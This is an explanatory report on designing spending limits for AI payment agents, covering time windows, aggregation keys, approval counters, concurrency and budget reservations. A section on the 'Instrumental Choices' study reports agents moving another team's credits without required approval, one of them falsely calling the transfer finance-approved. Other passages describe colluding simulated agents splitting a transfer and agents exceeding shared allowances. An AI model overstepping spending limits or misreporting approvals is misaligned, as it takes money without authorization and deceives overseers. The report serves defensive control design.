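Mohammadi tested a slow campaign, spread over three windows, in the simulated purchasing company. The software restored the full $250,000 budget at the start of each window, and 72% of the campaign got through. Charges totaled $750,000 even though every window stayed within its budget. The 72% depends on the size and pace of the simulated campaign. A rolling window of the same length would not have solved the problem, because it also frees the whole budget once per window.

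Mohammadi also tried a single budget for the whole period, set at 1.5 times the company's tolerance. It either shut off payments or made no difference ("an outage or a no-op"). This is a reason to keep the short limit when adding a long one. With a $20,000 daily limit, Monday's spending can use at most a third of a $60,000 weekly budget.

Several limits work together only if a payment must satisfy all of them. At Meow, a payment must pass all the customer's limits. Circle, which issues the USDC digital dollar, applies the stricter of two overlapping limits. AESP instead lets an owner give one agent several policies and approves a payment if any one of them permits it. An agent with a $20,000 daily policy and a $50,000 emergency policy can therefore spend $50,000 a day, and adding a tighter third policy doesn't reduce that amount. Wang relies on owners to avoid issuing overly broad policies,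 but requires a fingerprint or face scan to raise a limit.

### How current systems define the period

Circle lets customers cap what an agent's wallet sends per payment, per day, per week and per month. Customers who set their own limits have to set all four, each at least as large as the one before. By default, the wallet can send up to 100 USDC a month. *Permissions, Toggles, and Caps* (Arvanaghi, 2026) describes Meow's daily ceiling, which covers all of a customer's agents and every type of payment. *APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) presents a research prototype in which agents pay for data through simulated bank transfers.

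The most detailed rules come from UK open banking, though they were not written for AI agents. With variable recurring payments (VRPs), a customer authorizes a payment firm once to make repeated transfers of varying amounts. The customer's consent sets a maximum for each payment and at least one limit on the total for a period. Open Banking Limited's *Domestic VRP consents* defines the periods, and Yapily's *Mandate details* explains how one payment provider applies them.

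| System | Periods with a limit | When a period restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Circle agent wallets | Day, week, month | Not specified in the setup guide |
| Meow | Day | Midnight in the customer's chosen time zone |
| AESP | 24 hours, 7 days, month | The first two roll; the third is a calendar month |
| APEX | Day | Start of the calendar day |
| UK recurring payments | Day, week, fortnight, month, half-year, year | On calendar dates, or counted from the date of consent |

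Of the systems that define the period, only AESP has a true rolling limit. The UK option of counting from the date of consent only changes the day on which the limit resets. If a customer consents on the 16th, a monthly limit resets on the 16th of each month, so the payment firm can still send a full month's limit on the 15th and another on the 16th. For consents given on the 31st, Yapily resets the limit on the last day of shorter months.

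Under the UK rules, when a limit follows the calendar, the bank reduces it in the first period in proportion to the days left. A £300 monthly limit that starts on June 6 allows £250 in June, because 25 of the 30 days remain. If a customer consents on June 30, the June allowance is £10. Without the reduction, the firm could take £300 that day and £300 on July 1. The reduction applies only to the first period, so the firm could still take £300 on July 31 and £300 on August 1.

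Calendar limits also depend on the time zone in which they reset. Yapily restarts every period at midnight UTC, which is 1 a.m. in London in summer. For a company in New York it would be 7 or 8 p.m., so a burst of transactions around the reset could use two days' limits in one evening. A bank should state the time zone in the limit itself and keep the agent from changing it. Otherwise, switching from New York to London time at 8 p.m. in New York, when it is already the next day in London, could clear the day's total four hours early. A rolling limit measured in elapsed hours avoids the problem, including on the days when clocks change.

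### When a payment starts to count

A system can count a payment when the agent requests it, when the software releases it, or when the money settles. APEX counts only payments that have settled. In tests with simulated payments, its limits of $10 a request and $100 a day together reduced total spending from $550 to $400. Counting at settlement is reasonable there because the simulated payments settle almost at once. Under the same rule, an agent whose transfers settle on the next business day could send twelve payments of $5,000 on Tuesday while the day's total stayed at zero.

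Counting every request has the opposite fault, because an agent that retried a refused $4,800 payment five times would use up the day's limit without sending anything. UK banks therefore leave rejected payments out of the total, according to Open Banking Limited's *Variable Recurring Payments / Sweeping FAQs*.

AESP handles both problems by reserving the amount when it checks the payment, which also stops simultaneous requests from using the same remaining allowance. The reservation becomes a permanent charge once the software signs the payment. If signing fails, the software releases the amount. It never releases the amount after a signed payment has left the software, because the agent could still send that payment to the network. A payment that needs a person's approval goes through the same reservation step once approved, so an old approval doesn't bypass the day's total.

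Circle applies the same logic to token approvals, which let another program later withdraw up to a set amount from the owner's wallet. Circle counts the full amount when the agent submits the approval, even if the program never withdraws it, because the withdrawal can happen outside Circle's systems, where Circle can't check it. A bank can likewise count the whole of a credit line increase on the day the agent grants it.

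### Returned and scheduled payments

In the UK system, a refund does not restore room under the limit, which is the safer rule for short windows. If an agent pays $5,000 on Monday and the supplier returns it on Wednesday, software that subtracts the refund from Wednesday's total would let the agent send $25,000 that day under a $20,000 limit. Monday's payment had already dropped out of the 24-hour window, so the refund should not have increased what the agent could send.

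A payment and its return often fall within the same monthly window, and a limit that ignores the return can hold up real work. An agent that sends $4,800 to a closed account and then pays the right one has used $9,600 of its limit. A bank could let a person restore the $4,800 after confirming that the money is back. Restoring it automatically would let an agent and a cooperating payee send the same money back and forth any number of times, and some of the refunds might later be reversed.

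Scheduled payments can cause two problems with a daily limit. Suppose that on Monday an agent with a $20,000 daily limit schedules four $4,800 payments for Friday. If the software counts them on Monday, the agent can still spend the full $20,000 on Friday, so $39,200 can leave that day. If it counts them only on Friday, the agent can schedule more than the limit allows, and the company does not find out until then that some payments cannot go out. It is better to reserve the $19,200 against Friday's limit when the agent schedules the payments, and to check the total again before releasing them. UK recurring payments avoid the issue because they support only immediate payments.

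### What the UK standard leaves to contracts

The period rules described here are from version 4.0 of the UK standard. The latest version, 4.0.1, dates from March 18, 2026, according to Open Banking Limited's *Guidance on Change Management* (2026). It clarified existing requirements and added no major functions, according to Open Banking Limited's *OBL publishes Open Banking Standard v4.0.1*.

The payment firm and the customer's bank must both keep payments within the limits, so a faulty or compromised payment firm cannot exceed them alone. One consent can carry up to six period limits, and banks must support all six. The strictest protection applies to "sweeping", which means moving money between a customer's own accounts. For other payments, Open Banking Limited's *Variable Recurring Payments API Profile* lets a bank add its own limits. A bank that has a contract with the payment firm may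 also accept a consent without limits, and the firm then supplies the limits with each payment. An agent acting for that firm could raise its own limit unless the contract or the bank's software prevents it.

The system also excludes accounts that need more than one person to authorize a payment, so a business cannot combine these limits with dual approval on the same account. The bank applies each consent's limits separately, so a customer who authorizes two firms to pay the same supplier up to £300 a month each has authorized up to £600 a month in total.

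## Which payments are added together

UK banks add up recurring payments by consent, not by supplier. A limit that groups payments by the wrong key can let through a total it was meant to block, even if its time window is right.

Suppose a supplier sends a $45,000 invoice and an agent pays it as ten payments of $4,500. The agent may make payments of up to $5,000 each without approval and may spend up to $20,000 per calendar day. On Monday it sends four payments, $18,000 in all, and the daily limit blocks the fifth because it would bring the total to $22,500. The agent sends four more on Tuesday and the last two on Wednesday. It has then paid the full $45,000, nine times the approval threshold, without any approval, and a weekly limit of $60,000 would not have prevented this.

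A running total for each invoice stops the series at the second payment. The first payment brings the total to $4,500. The second would bring it to $9,000, which is over the threshold, so the software holds it for a person to review. If the software can also read the invoice amount, it can compare $45,000 with the threshold and hold the first payment too.

Written out, the software gives each payment a label *k*, keeps a total *S*<sub>*k*</sub> for each label, and asks a person to approve a payment of amount *a* if

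*S*<sub>*k*</sub> + *a* > *T*,

where *T* is the threshold for that kind of label. The daily limit above used the agent as the label, and the better rule used the invoice number. Changing the key only changes which earlier payments belong in *S*<sub>*k*</sub>, but here that determines whether a person sees the payment.

### Eight keys compared

| Key | What it adds up | How a large sum can still get through | Lawful payments it can hold up |
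|---|---|---|---|
| Session | One run of an agent's work | The next session starts at zero | A long batch of unrelated invoices |
| Agent | Everything one agent pays | Several agents each pay a part | The work of an agent with many suppliers |
| Workflow | All agents on one process, such as supplier payments | Part of the sum leaves through another process | Month-end payment runs |
| Customer | All agents acting for one bank customer | The sum is small beside the customer's normal day | Payroll and tax payments |
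| Payee | All payments to one supplier | The supplier appears under several names or accounts | Weekly bills from a regular supplier |
| Beneficial owner | All payees that one person owns or controls | The payer doesn't know who owns them | Unrelated businesses with a shared owner |
| Invoice | All payments of one invoice, however long they take | The supplier sends several smaller invoices | Agreed installments |
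| Payment rail | All payments over one network, such as instant transfers | The sum is spread over several networks | The work of a company that uses only one network |

The first four keys describe who is paying. Limits on these totals cap the damage from a faulty or compromised agent, but they must be high enough for a normal day's payments, and a $45,000 invoice can fit under them. Limits on totals by payee, owner or invoice can be much lower, because a company pays most suppliers only a few times a month. A total by payment rail lets a company set a lower limit on instant transfers, which it cannot reverse, than on card payments, but it is a poor way to find a split invoice.

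The session is the weakest key for adding up payments, because anything that restarts the agent also resets the total. A session limit is useful only as an extra limit within one based on another key.

Tight limits on the total paid to each payee also delay legitimate payments. A freight carrier that bills $2,400 a week would exceed a $5,000 limit over 30 days on its third bill. Someone would have to review the carrier's bills every month unless the company had approved the arrangement in advance.

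The label also has to come from a source the agent cannot alter. If the agent types the invoice number itself, it can enter "INV-2207" once and "2207" the next time, by accident or on purpose, and the software will keep two totals for one invoice. The software should match each payment to an invoice already in the accounting system and put all unmatched payments into one shared total with a low limit.

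### Suppliers with the same owner

American rules on cash reporting have dealt with these questions for decades. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The federal regulation, eCFR's *Aggregation*, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank must include transactions at all its domestic branches, and a weekend deposit counts toward the next business day. Cash paid in and cash paid out are totaled separately, so a $6,000 deposit and a $6,000 withdrawal on the same day do not require a report.

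The words "by or on behalf of" mean that a bank keeps one total for the person at the counter and another for the person whose money it is. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) gives the example of a person who deposits $5,000 in a personal account and later that day deposits $6,000 in an employer's account. The bank must report $11,000, although the money belongs to two parties. A company with AI agents can likewise keep one total for the agent that sends the payments and another for the party they benefit, and hold a payment if either total is too high.

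FinCEN presumes that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even when one person owns them all, so a bank should not add their cash together automatically. It may decide that they are not independent and combine them if they have the same staff and address, if one company's account repeatedly pays another's expenses, or if the business accounts pay the owner's personal bills. In FinCEN's example, two such companies deposit $6,000 and $5,000 on one day, and the bank reports $11,000. Once a bank has decided that companies are not independent, it should keep combining them.

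This is a sensible model for payees. Software can flag two suppliers that share an address or a bank account, and a person can decide whether to merge their totals for later payments as well. But a company knows much less about its suppliers than a bank knows about its account holders. It may have only a name, an address and an account number, so a total by beneficial owner will miss the connection between suppliers when their owner uses different details for each one.

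### Deliberate splitting and innocent accumulation

Splitting cash transactions to avoid a report is a crime in the United States called structuring. The U.S. Code section *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* covers anyone who structures a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules, or who attempts or helps to do so. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offense accompanies another crime or is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

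The ban on structuring is wider than the counting rule. According to *Appendix G*, published by the FFIEC, the council of US banking regulators, a person can structure transactions of any amount, at one or more banks, over one or more days. The total need not pass $10,000 at any one bank on any one day. According to FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), deposits of $9,900 on several different days never trigger a cash report, because the counting rule covers one business day, but they are still structuring if the customer meant to avoid the report. A bank's monitoring should look for such deposits over several days, and how closely it looks depends on the bank's customers and products.

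An invoice split into several payments needs two kinds of control. A daily total is easy to compute and explain, but it misses a series of payments that runs from Monday to Wednesday. A total kept over a longer period for each payee or invoice catches the series but produces more false alarms.

If a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday, FFIEC tells banks to look at the account's history and the nature of the transactions before concluding that the customer is structuring. Ten payments of $4,500 to one supplier could likewise be a split invoice, ten deliveries or ten agreed installments. The payment record looks the same in each case, so telling them apart requires the invoices and the contract. Some patterns deserve a closer look, such as ten equal payments soon after the software refused one for $45,000.

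Purpose is even harder to establish when the payer is an AI agent. An agent that splits a payment after a refusal may be hiding something from its owner or trying to finish its task, and the reasons it writes down may not be the real ones. A control on the total holds the second payment in either case, and a person then finds out why there were ten payments. The company should correct an agent that splits payments to get past a threshold, but it should pay an honest supplier who bills in installments.

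The structuring law concerns government reports and records, so it would probably not cover an agent that splits a payment only to stay under its own company's threshold. The EU's 2014 directive on public procurement is a closer equivalent. It forbids a public buyer to split a purchase if the effect is to keep it outside the directive, unless there are objective reasons for the split. Software can check the effect of a split far more easily than its purpose, and the exception allows for purchases that really are separate.

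Acting on totals alone can generate many reports that law enforcement never accesses. Financial institutions filed about 21.5 million cash reports in 2025, according to the House Financial Services Committee (2026), which complained to FinCEN that the $10,000 threshold has not changed in more than fifty years. The committee cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, the auditor that works for Congress, that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of such reports, although that figure doesn't measure how many people the reports deter. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reports that FinCEN's director said in July that officials may raise the threshold. A false alarm does more harm when it holds up a payment than when it adds a report to a database.

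### Counters that reset when a person steps in

EU law takes a different approach to small payments and ends the counting period with an event instead of a date. Banks must normally apply strong customer authentication, which means checking two kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) exempts small payments until too many have accumulated since the last such check. The consolidated text of September 2023 sets these amounts:

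| Payment | Maximum for each payment | Maximum since the last authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Contactless, in a shop | €50 | €150, or five payments |
| Remote, such as online | €30 | €100, or five payments |

The "or" lets the bank apply either the amount limit or the number limit without having to apply both, as the European Banking Authority (EBA)'s *Contactless payments at point of sale* confirms. A bank that counts only the number can let through five contactless payments of €50, a total of €250. The amount test adds up only the *previous* payments, so, read literally, it lets a customer who has spent €150 make another €50 payment and reach €200. A company that copies the rule for its agents should include the new payment in the sum.

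Payments can be added up per account or per payment instrument. A customer may pay from one account with both a plastic card and a phone. The EBA's *Application of the low-value contactless exemption* requires a separate counter for each, so the two together allow €300 between checks under the amount limit. The party that raised the question had argued that a single counter would be less secure, because authenticating with the card would also reset the count for a stolen phone, and a thief could keep using the phone as long as the owner kept authenticating with the card. The EBA based its answer on the legal definition of a payment instrument and did not rule on the security argument.

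If fifty agents share a cumulative limit and a person's approval of one agent's payment resets the total, the other forty-nine get a fresh allowance that nobody meant to give them. Separate counters for each agent avoid this but don't track the combined total. A better rule keeps the combined total and, after an approval, subtracts only the payments that the person reviewed.

These amounts may change. According to A&L Goodbody's *PSD3 and PSR*, new standards under the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation will replace the 2018 regulation and adjust the exemptions, possibly setting different thresholds for businesses and consumers.

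### Approving the next payment or reviewing the series

Suppose the company puts an EU-style counter on the $45,000 invoice. The software adds up payments to the supplier, asks a person for approval when the total would pass $5,000, and resets to zero after each approval. The first $4,500 payment goes out automatically, the second needs approval, and the pattern repeats. By the end, a person has approved five payments of $4,500 and the other five have gone out without review, but no one has considered whether to pay the full $45,000.

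Removing the reset helps only a little. The person now gets nine requests for $4,500 each and may approve them all, particularly if they arrive over three days or go to different people.

The person approving a payment needs to see the whole series it belongs to. When a customer approves several remote payments in one batch, the EU regulation requires an authentication code specific to the batch total and the named payees, and any change to the amount or payee invalidates the code. Applying the same rule to the invoice, the software holds the second payment and shows the person the $4,500 already sent, the $40,500 still to come, the invoice and the supplier. The person approves or rejects the whole $45,000, and the approval covers only that supplier and amount.

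The request should also go to whoever would have approved a single payment of $45,000. Otherwise, splitting an invoice would still let a lower-ranking person approve it, even if the payments are totaled per invoice. *Provable Authority* requires two human approvers for payments above $25,000, so this series would need two. If the approvers reject the series, the first $4,500 has already gone and someone has to try to recover it. Holding the first payment avoids that problem when the software knows the invoice amount.

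Companies need a way to approve regular suppliers once. Under the EU rules, a customer authenticates when setting up a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee, and the bank may skip authentication for the rest. A customer can also put a payee on a list of trusted beneficiaries. Neither exemption sets a maximum total, so a company that adapts them for agents should add one. It could approve the freight carrier for $2,400 a week until December, up to a total of $31,200, and have the software hold anything beyond that.

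An approved exception should not enlarge the agent's ordinary limit. Mohammadi proposes that the approver create a separate allocation and charge the payment to that, so the accounts show the extra exposure as a risk that someone chose to take. In the purchasing simulation, an approver who could approve up to 50 actions per window added $75,000 of exposure this way and restored 93% of the work that came after the burst.

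### Totals at several levels

A payment can count toward several totals at once. Suppose a company allows each agent $20,000 a day, its supplier-payments workflow $40,000, and all agents together $60,000. It also holds any payment that would bring the total for an invoice or supplier above $5,000 without approval. An agent wants to pay a new supplier $4,000. Today the agent has already sent $12,000, its workflow $37,000 and all agents together $45,000. The payment would bring the supplier's total to $4,000, the agent's to $16,000 and the company's to $49,000, all within their limits, but it would bring the workflow's to $41,000, so the software holds it.

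The two workflow limits deliberately add up to $80,000, more than the company's $60,000 limit. Either workflow can use more than half of the company's limit on a busy day, but neither can use all of it and block the other's payments. If the two limits added up to exactly $60,000, part of the company's limit would go unused whenever one workflow was quiet.

Mohammadi tested this with a malfunctioning workflow that was using up the shared budget. With one flat budget, a second workflow that was working normally completed 48% of its work. With a sub-budget of 60% of the total, the second workflow completed 89%, and the company stayed within its overall limit.

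Which limit stopped a payment can help determine who should review it. If an agent reaches its own limit, its supervisor can probably deal with it. If total payments to a supplier are too high, whoever manages that supplier's contract should review them. If a company-wide limit is reached by mid-morning, the treasurer should investigate, because many agents may be reacting to the same event.

### A $1.5 million transfer in pieces

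Mohammadi's simulation also included a splitting attack, in which colluding agents got a $1.5 million transfer past the $50,000 cap on each purchase by breaking it into smaller orders. After three quarters of the money was recovered, the company lost about $375,000, or 1.5 times the amount it could tolerate. Losses from ordinary purchases were 2.4 times that amount, which brought the total to 3.9 times.

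With a shared company-wide budget, only $459,000 of the $1.5 million went through, no matter how finely the attackers split it. At 52 cents on the dollar, thirty orders of $50,000 and three hundred orders of $5,000 would both cost $780,000, far more than the $250,000 available. Splitting helps an attacker only when a rule treats several small payments more leniently than one large payment of the same total.

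Still, $459,000 is a lot to lose to an attack that the control stopped. The simulated software did not detect that the orders were parts of one transfer, and refused the rest only because its budget ran out. It would not have caught the split invoice, because paying the $45,000 uses only $23,400 of a $250,000 budget, and on a quiet day all ten payments would go through. Mohammadi's totals cover the agent, its workflow and the company, which are all on the paying side. Catching the invoice also takes a total on the receiving side.

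Capping each agent at 5% of the budget reduced the amount the attackers moved from $459,000 to $200,000. Twenty colluding agents could still use up the whole budget, but even forty could not exceed the company's limit. The agents were simulated and followed a script, so the result measures how well the ledger resists splitting, not how often a real agent would try it.

### What agents did when a budget ran short

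*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents break rules to finish a task. Ten language models were given seven office tasks in a sealed test environment. In one, a team is about to run out of cloud credits, which will slow its services. The agent can scale services back, ask for an extension and record a budget decision. It also has a working tool that moves credits from another team, but these transfers require the finance department's approval. This task resembles the problem of an agent that has reached its limit with work still to do, although none of the seven tasks involved splitting a payment.

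Each task came in eight versions, and each model attempted each version three times, for 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), but two of the versions permitted it, and the reported differences between versions imply that about 18 of the 86 cases came from those two. Three tasks, including the budget task, produced 73 of the cases.

Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect. Across all seven tasks, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the official route worked and the rules forbade the shortcut, and in 37 of 210 when the official route was blocked. Vague rules raised the rate by 4.8 percentage points, and telling the agents that the task was critical made no difference. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86 runs in which an agent took the shortcut, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 accounted for none. All ten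 models tested are older than the strongest models now on sale, so this ranking is already out of date, but the effect of a blocked route is more likely to last.

In two runs of the budget task, the agent tried the permitted steps and was still 500 credits short. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, took 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would reconcile the transfer later. In a different run, under vague rules, Gemini 3 Flash described an unauthorized transfer as finance-approved. Most agents that took a shortcut knew there were rules. A review of the records confirmed 83 of the 86 cases as shortcuts toward the task. In 74 of them the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened a document that set out the rules or limits. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence that the models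 were strategically planning against their users.

The researchers then tried to fix the problem in the two Gemini models, on the three worst tasks with the official route blocked. The agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder to report obstacles, a specific rule in the prompt, and an accepted way to report that the task was blocked each cut this to 4 of 18. The samples are small, but the three results are consistent, and the reporting option is easy to build. An agent that reaches its limit should have somewhere to send the payment instead of going around the limit. Of the 12 shortcuts that remained across the three fixes, nine were in the budget task, where the transfer tool still worked, so instructions alone are not enough.

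An agent can evade a team's spending limit by moving credits between teams, which changes which total the spending counts toward. If two teams may each spend $20,000 and an agent moves $5,000 of the second team's allowance to the first, the first team can spend $25,000 without breaking any limit on its own account. A company-wide total still holds spending to $40,000, but it doesn't protect the team that lost the allowance. The tool that moves allowances therefore needs the same approval as a payment, and an agent should never be able to raise its own limit by drawing on someone else's.

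## Keeping a limit exact when many agents pay at once

A limit can count the right payments over the right period and still fail if the software checks several payments at the same moment. Suppose an agent has a daily limit of $20,000 and has already spent $16,000 today. Ten parallel sessions of the agent each have a $4,000 invoice to pay. All ten read the day's total, find $4,000 left and pay. Together they send $40,000, bringing the day's total to $56,000.

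Each of the ten checks was correct when the software made it. The limit failed because other payments went out after a session read the total but before it paid. The overrun may not appear in the record. If every session writes back its own total of $16,000 plus $4,000, the record ends the day at exactly $20,000.

An ordinary program that checks a limit and then pays leaves a gap of perhaps a few milliseconds between the two steps. With an AI agent the gap can be much longer, because the model may take several seconds to write its next tool call and a person may take hours to approve it. More sessions can act on the same figure during a longer gap.

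### 256 requests against a budget for 50

Peng calls this failure stale authorization, because the permission to pay is based on a total that has since changed. In the smallest example, a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits, and two agents each transfer one credit, one from Alice's account and one from Bob's. Both transfers pass the check against the old total of 9, and spending reaches 11. A database that checks only whether two programs are changing the same account detects no conflict, because the transfers share only the team's total.

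Peng then ran 256 competing transfers against a budget with room for 50. When the software checked the total and then paid, an average of 79 transfers went through over five runs. When it supplied the total to Cedar, a separate policy engine, 81 went through. The software refused any request that read the total after it had reached the limit, so the extra 30 or so were already in progress by then. Four methods that tied the check to the payment each let through exactly 50: a single lock, a hand-written database transaction, and two versions of Peng's own prototype, MasuGate.

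Software needs to enforce a shared limit, because agents that can see the current total may still exceed it. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gave teams of three agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, a shared allowance of 20 commands for one task. The five ordinary teams ran 57 to 72 commands each. Showing agents the live count reduced the median from 70 to 29, but four of the five teams still went over. When software refused the twenty-first command, every team stopped at 20, although the agents tried between 1 and 32 more. The samples are small and the allowance covered commands rather than money, but this test used a live model, which Peng's did not.

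Enforcement can fail if the software counts the wrong thing. In an earlier round of Heng's study, software also enforced a limit, but it counted entries in the task's own ledger instead of commands, and the teams issued 22 to 67 commands.

### Locks, transactions and version checks

The simplest remedy is a lock. A session takes the lock before it reads the total, and no other session can read the total until the first has paid, updated the total and released the lock. In the example, the first session pays $4,000, and the other nine find none of the limit left. One lock for the whole company keeps every limit exact, but payments go out one at a time. If each payment takes two seconds because the software waits for the bank to answer, the company can make only 30 a minute. If the software holds the lock while a person decides whether to approve a payment, no other session can pay until that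 person decides.

A separate lock for each limit lets payments that share no limit go ahead together. Peng compared separate locks with a single lock for all limits, using 512 transfers from 32 clients, spread over 16 budgets. When each transfer did almost no work inside the lock, the single lock was slightly faster, at about 102 transfers a second against 89. When each transfer took an extra 10 milliseconds, the single lock handled 53 a second and the separate locks 86. These speeds come from a prototype on one computer. Still, fifty agents that each pay every five seconds make only ten payments a second, so a single lock would be enough for a small fleet if the software never holds it while waiting for a bank or a person.

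A database transaction groups several changes so that the database applies all of them or none. The limit holds if the check, the payment and the new total are in one transaction, and the database makes transactions that use the same total take effect one at a time. This works well for transfers between accounts at one bank, where the payment is itself a change in the bank's database.

A single database transaction cannot keep the total exact when a payment leaves through another institution, because the database cannot undo a wire. If the software saves the new total and crashes before paying, the total includes a payment that never went out, and if it pays first, a crash can leave that payment out of the total. Peng's prototype moves money only inside its own database, and Peng leaves outside payments to future work.

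Another method checks at the end whether anything has changed, instead of holding a lock while the agent is thinking. In *Insuring Every Action*, an authorization records the version number of the budget ledger at the time of the quote. If the version has changed by the time the agent acts, the authorization is void and the agent must get a new quote. This keeps the limit exact, but it can waste a lot of work when many agents pay against the same limit at once. Suppose ten sessions each want to pay $400 from the last $4,000. All ten payments fit, but the first voids the other nine quotes, the second voids eight, and so on, so the ten payments could need 55 quotes.

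### Reserve, confirm, cancel, expire

A reservation, which sets money aside before a payment goes out, avoids both the long lock and the repeated quotes. Let *L* be the limit, *C* the total of confirmed payments in the window and *R* the total of outstanding reservations. A payment of amount *a* then goes through these steps:

1. Reserve. In one indivisible step, the software checks that *C* + *R* + *a* ≤ *L*, adds *a* to *R*, and records the reservation with a deadline. If the sum is over *L*, it refuses the payment.
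2. Send. The software checks that the reservation is still live, marks it as sent, and only then instructs the bank.
3. Confirm. When the bank reports that a payment of *b* went through, where *b* is no more than *a*, the software subtracts *a* from *R* and adds *b* to *C*.
4. Cancel. If the payment certainly did not go out, the software subtracts *a* from *R*.
5. Expire. If the deadline passes and the software never marked the reservation as sent, it cancels it. If it did mark it as sent, the reservation stays until the bank reports what happened.

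In the example, the first session's request brings the sum to $16,000 + $0 + $4,000, which is exactly the limit, so the software reserves the money. For the other nine, the sum is $16,000 + $4,000 + $4,000, which is over the limit, so the software refuses. If the first payment fails before it leaves, the software cancels the reservation and another session can use the $4,000. The software needs a lock only while it updates these figures, not while it waits for the bank.

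If a payment is still unresolved at midnight, the bank may still send it. The software should therefore carry the reservation into each new day's total until the payment is resolved, instead of clearing it with the old day's total.

TigerBeetle's *Two-Phase Transfers* describes the same sequence as a built-in feature of a financial database. A pending transfer reserves the amount, and a program later posts (confirms) or voids it. Each pending transfer can be resolved only once, and posting it can never break the account's balance limit, because the reserved amount already counts against that limit.

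TigerBeetle also lets a pending transfer expire, which automatically returns the whole amount to the account. This is safe only if nothing has happened outside the database in the meantime. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example where expiry would be unsafe. A coordinator has a budget for two paid requests and assigns one each to workers A and B. B uses its request. A sends its request too, but the reply is lost. The coordinator eventually assumes that A has failed, takes back its allowance and lets B spend it. Then A's original request completes, bringing the total to three paid requests.

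Waiting longer before the refund does not help, because a request that never arrived and a reply that never came back look the same to the sender. Zhu and Wang therefore return the money to the budget only when the receiver proves that it did not carry out the request and never will. Without that proof, the amount stays charged, permanently if necessary. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) applies a similar rule in software that runs agents, releasing a reservation if the action certainly never started and charging the maximum if nobody can tell. A company that uses TigerBeetle and pays through an outside bank should leave automatic expiry off and void unsent payments itself.

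The drawback is that a payment with an unknown outcome still counts against the limit. One such payment of $4,000 blocks a fifth of a $20,000 limit until the bank reports the outcome. This is inconvenient under a daily limit, which resets, but worse under a fixed project budget, where the $4,000 stays blocked until someone finds out whether the payment went through.

### Approvals that go stale

A person's approval can go out of date, just as a software check can. Suppose the daily limit is $20,000 and the day's total is $14,000 at noon, when the agent asks to pay a $6,000 invoice. The invoice is above the approval threshold and would bring the total exactly to the limit. At one o'clock the agent pays a $4,800 freight bill, which needs no approval. At two o'clock the person approves the invoice, but paying it would now bring the total to $24,800.

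If the software treats the approval as final, it exceeds the limit. If it checks the total again at two o'clock, it stays within the limit but refuses a payment that a person has just approved. If it reserves the $6,000 at noon, the approved payment can still go through at two, but the freight bill has to wait, even if the person later rejects the invoice.

Peng tested these choices with one transfer that waited one second for approval, 16 transfers from other budgets, and one competing transfer from the same budget. Under rechecking, the competing transfer went through first and the approved transfer then failed. Under reservations, the software refused the competing transfer at once and the approved transfer went through. All 16 unrelated transfers finished during the wait under both methods, but none did when one global lock was held throughout.

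A larger test used up to 64 teams and made a tenth of the transfers wait for approval. Reservations preserved every pending approval. Rechecking invalidated them all, because the test was designed so that competing transfers always used the room left under the limit first. A company that seldom comes near its limit would lose few approvals by rechecking. Reservations also slowed unrelated transfers when the system was crowded. With eight teams or fewer, all of these transfers finished within the one-second wait under both methods, but with 64 teams only 12% did under reservations and 18% under rechecking.

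Reservations suit most invoices, because the approver's time is worth more than a short delay to another payment. But an agent can block its own limit with pending requests. Three requests for $6,000 each tie up $18,000, whether or not anyone approves them. The software should give each request a deadline and cap the total reserved for pending requests. Wang's AESP protocol reserves the money only after a person approves, which avoids the blocking but can waste the approval if the limit has been used up by then.

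### A simulated purchasing department

Peng also compared MasuGate with two products for governing agents, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and Omnigent. Each run had 256 purchases that drew on eight teams' budgets and the stock of 16 items. A script chose the items in place of a live model. It paused 50 milliseconds to imitate a model thinking and, for about a fifth of the purchases, one second to imitate a person reviewing them. The busiest team had spent 9,000 of its 10,000 units and had room for one more order. Each user also had a daily allowance of $1.00 for running the agent, at $0.10 a purchase. The table gives averages over five runs.

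| System | Purchases completed | Completed within every limit | Approvals still valid at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | 71.6 | 59.0 | 11.6 of 14.2 |
| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 | 1.6 of 20.8 |
| MasuGate, rechecking | 70.6 | 70.6 | 4.4 of 4.4 |
| MasuGate, reservations | 70.6 | 70.6 | 13.8 of 13.8 |

Microsoft's toolkit has its own counter for the cost of running agents, which checks and charges in one step. No user went over the daily allowance in any run. But the toolkit checked team budgets and stock before the pauses, and the purchases went through after them. One team and one item went over their limits in every run. Omnigent's daily-cost rule reads the running total without reserving anything, and in its worst result eight users, all eight teams and one item were over their limits.

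Peng built MasuGate and chose how to connect the other two products to the database, so the test doesn't show everything they can do. A company could put their decisions inside its own database transactions. The script also fixed how often purchases competed for the same budget, which may happen less often with real agents. Still, the result shows that an exact counter protects only the quantity it counts.

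### Handing part of a budget to a sub-agent

An agent with a large job often starts other agents to do parts of it. Suppose an agent with $12,000 left to spend starts three sub-agents and allows each to spend the remaining balance. If each sub-agent keeps its own copy of the balance, the three can spend $36,000 in total. A signed permission to spend up to $12,000 has the same weakness, because the agent can give a copy to each sub-agent and every copy is valid. Zhu and Wang make this point about permission tokens in general.

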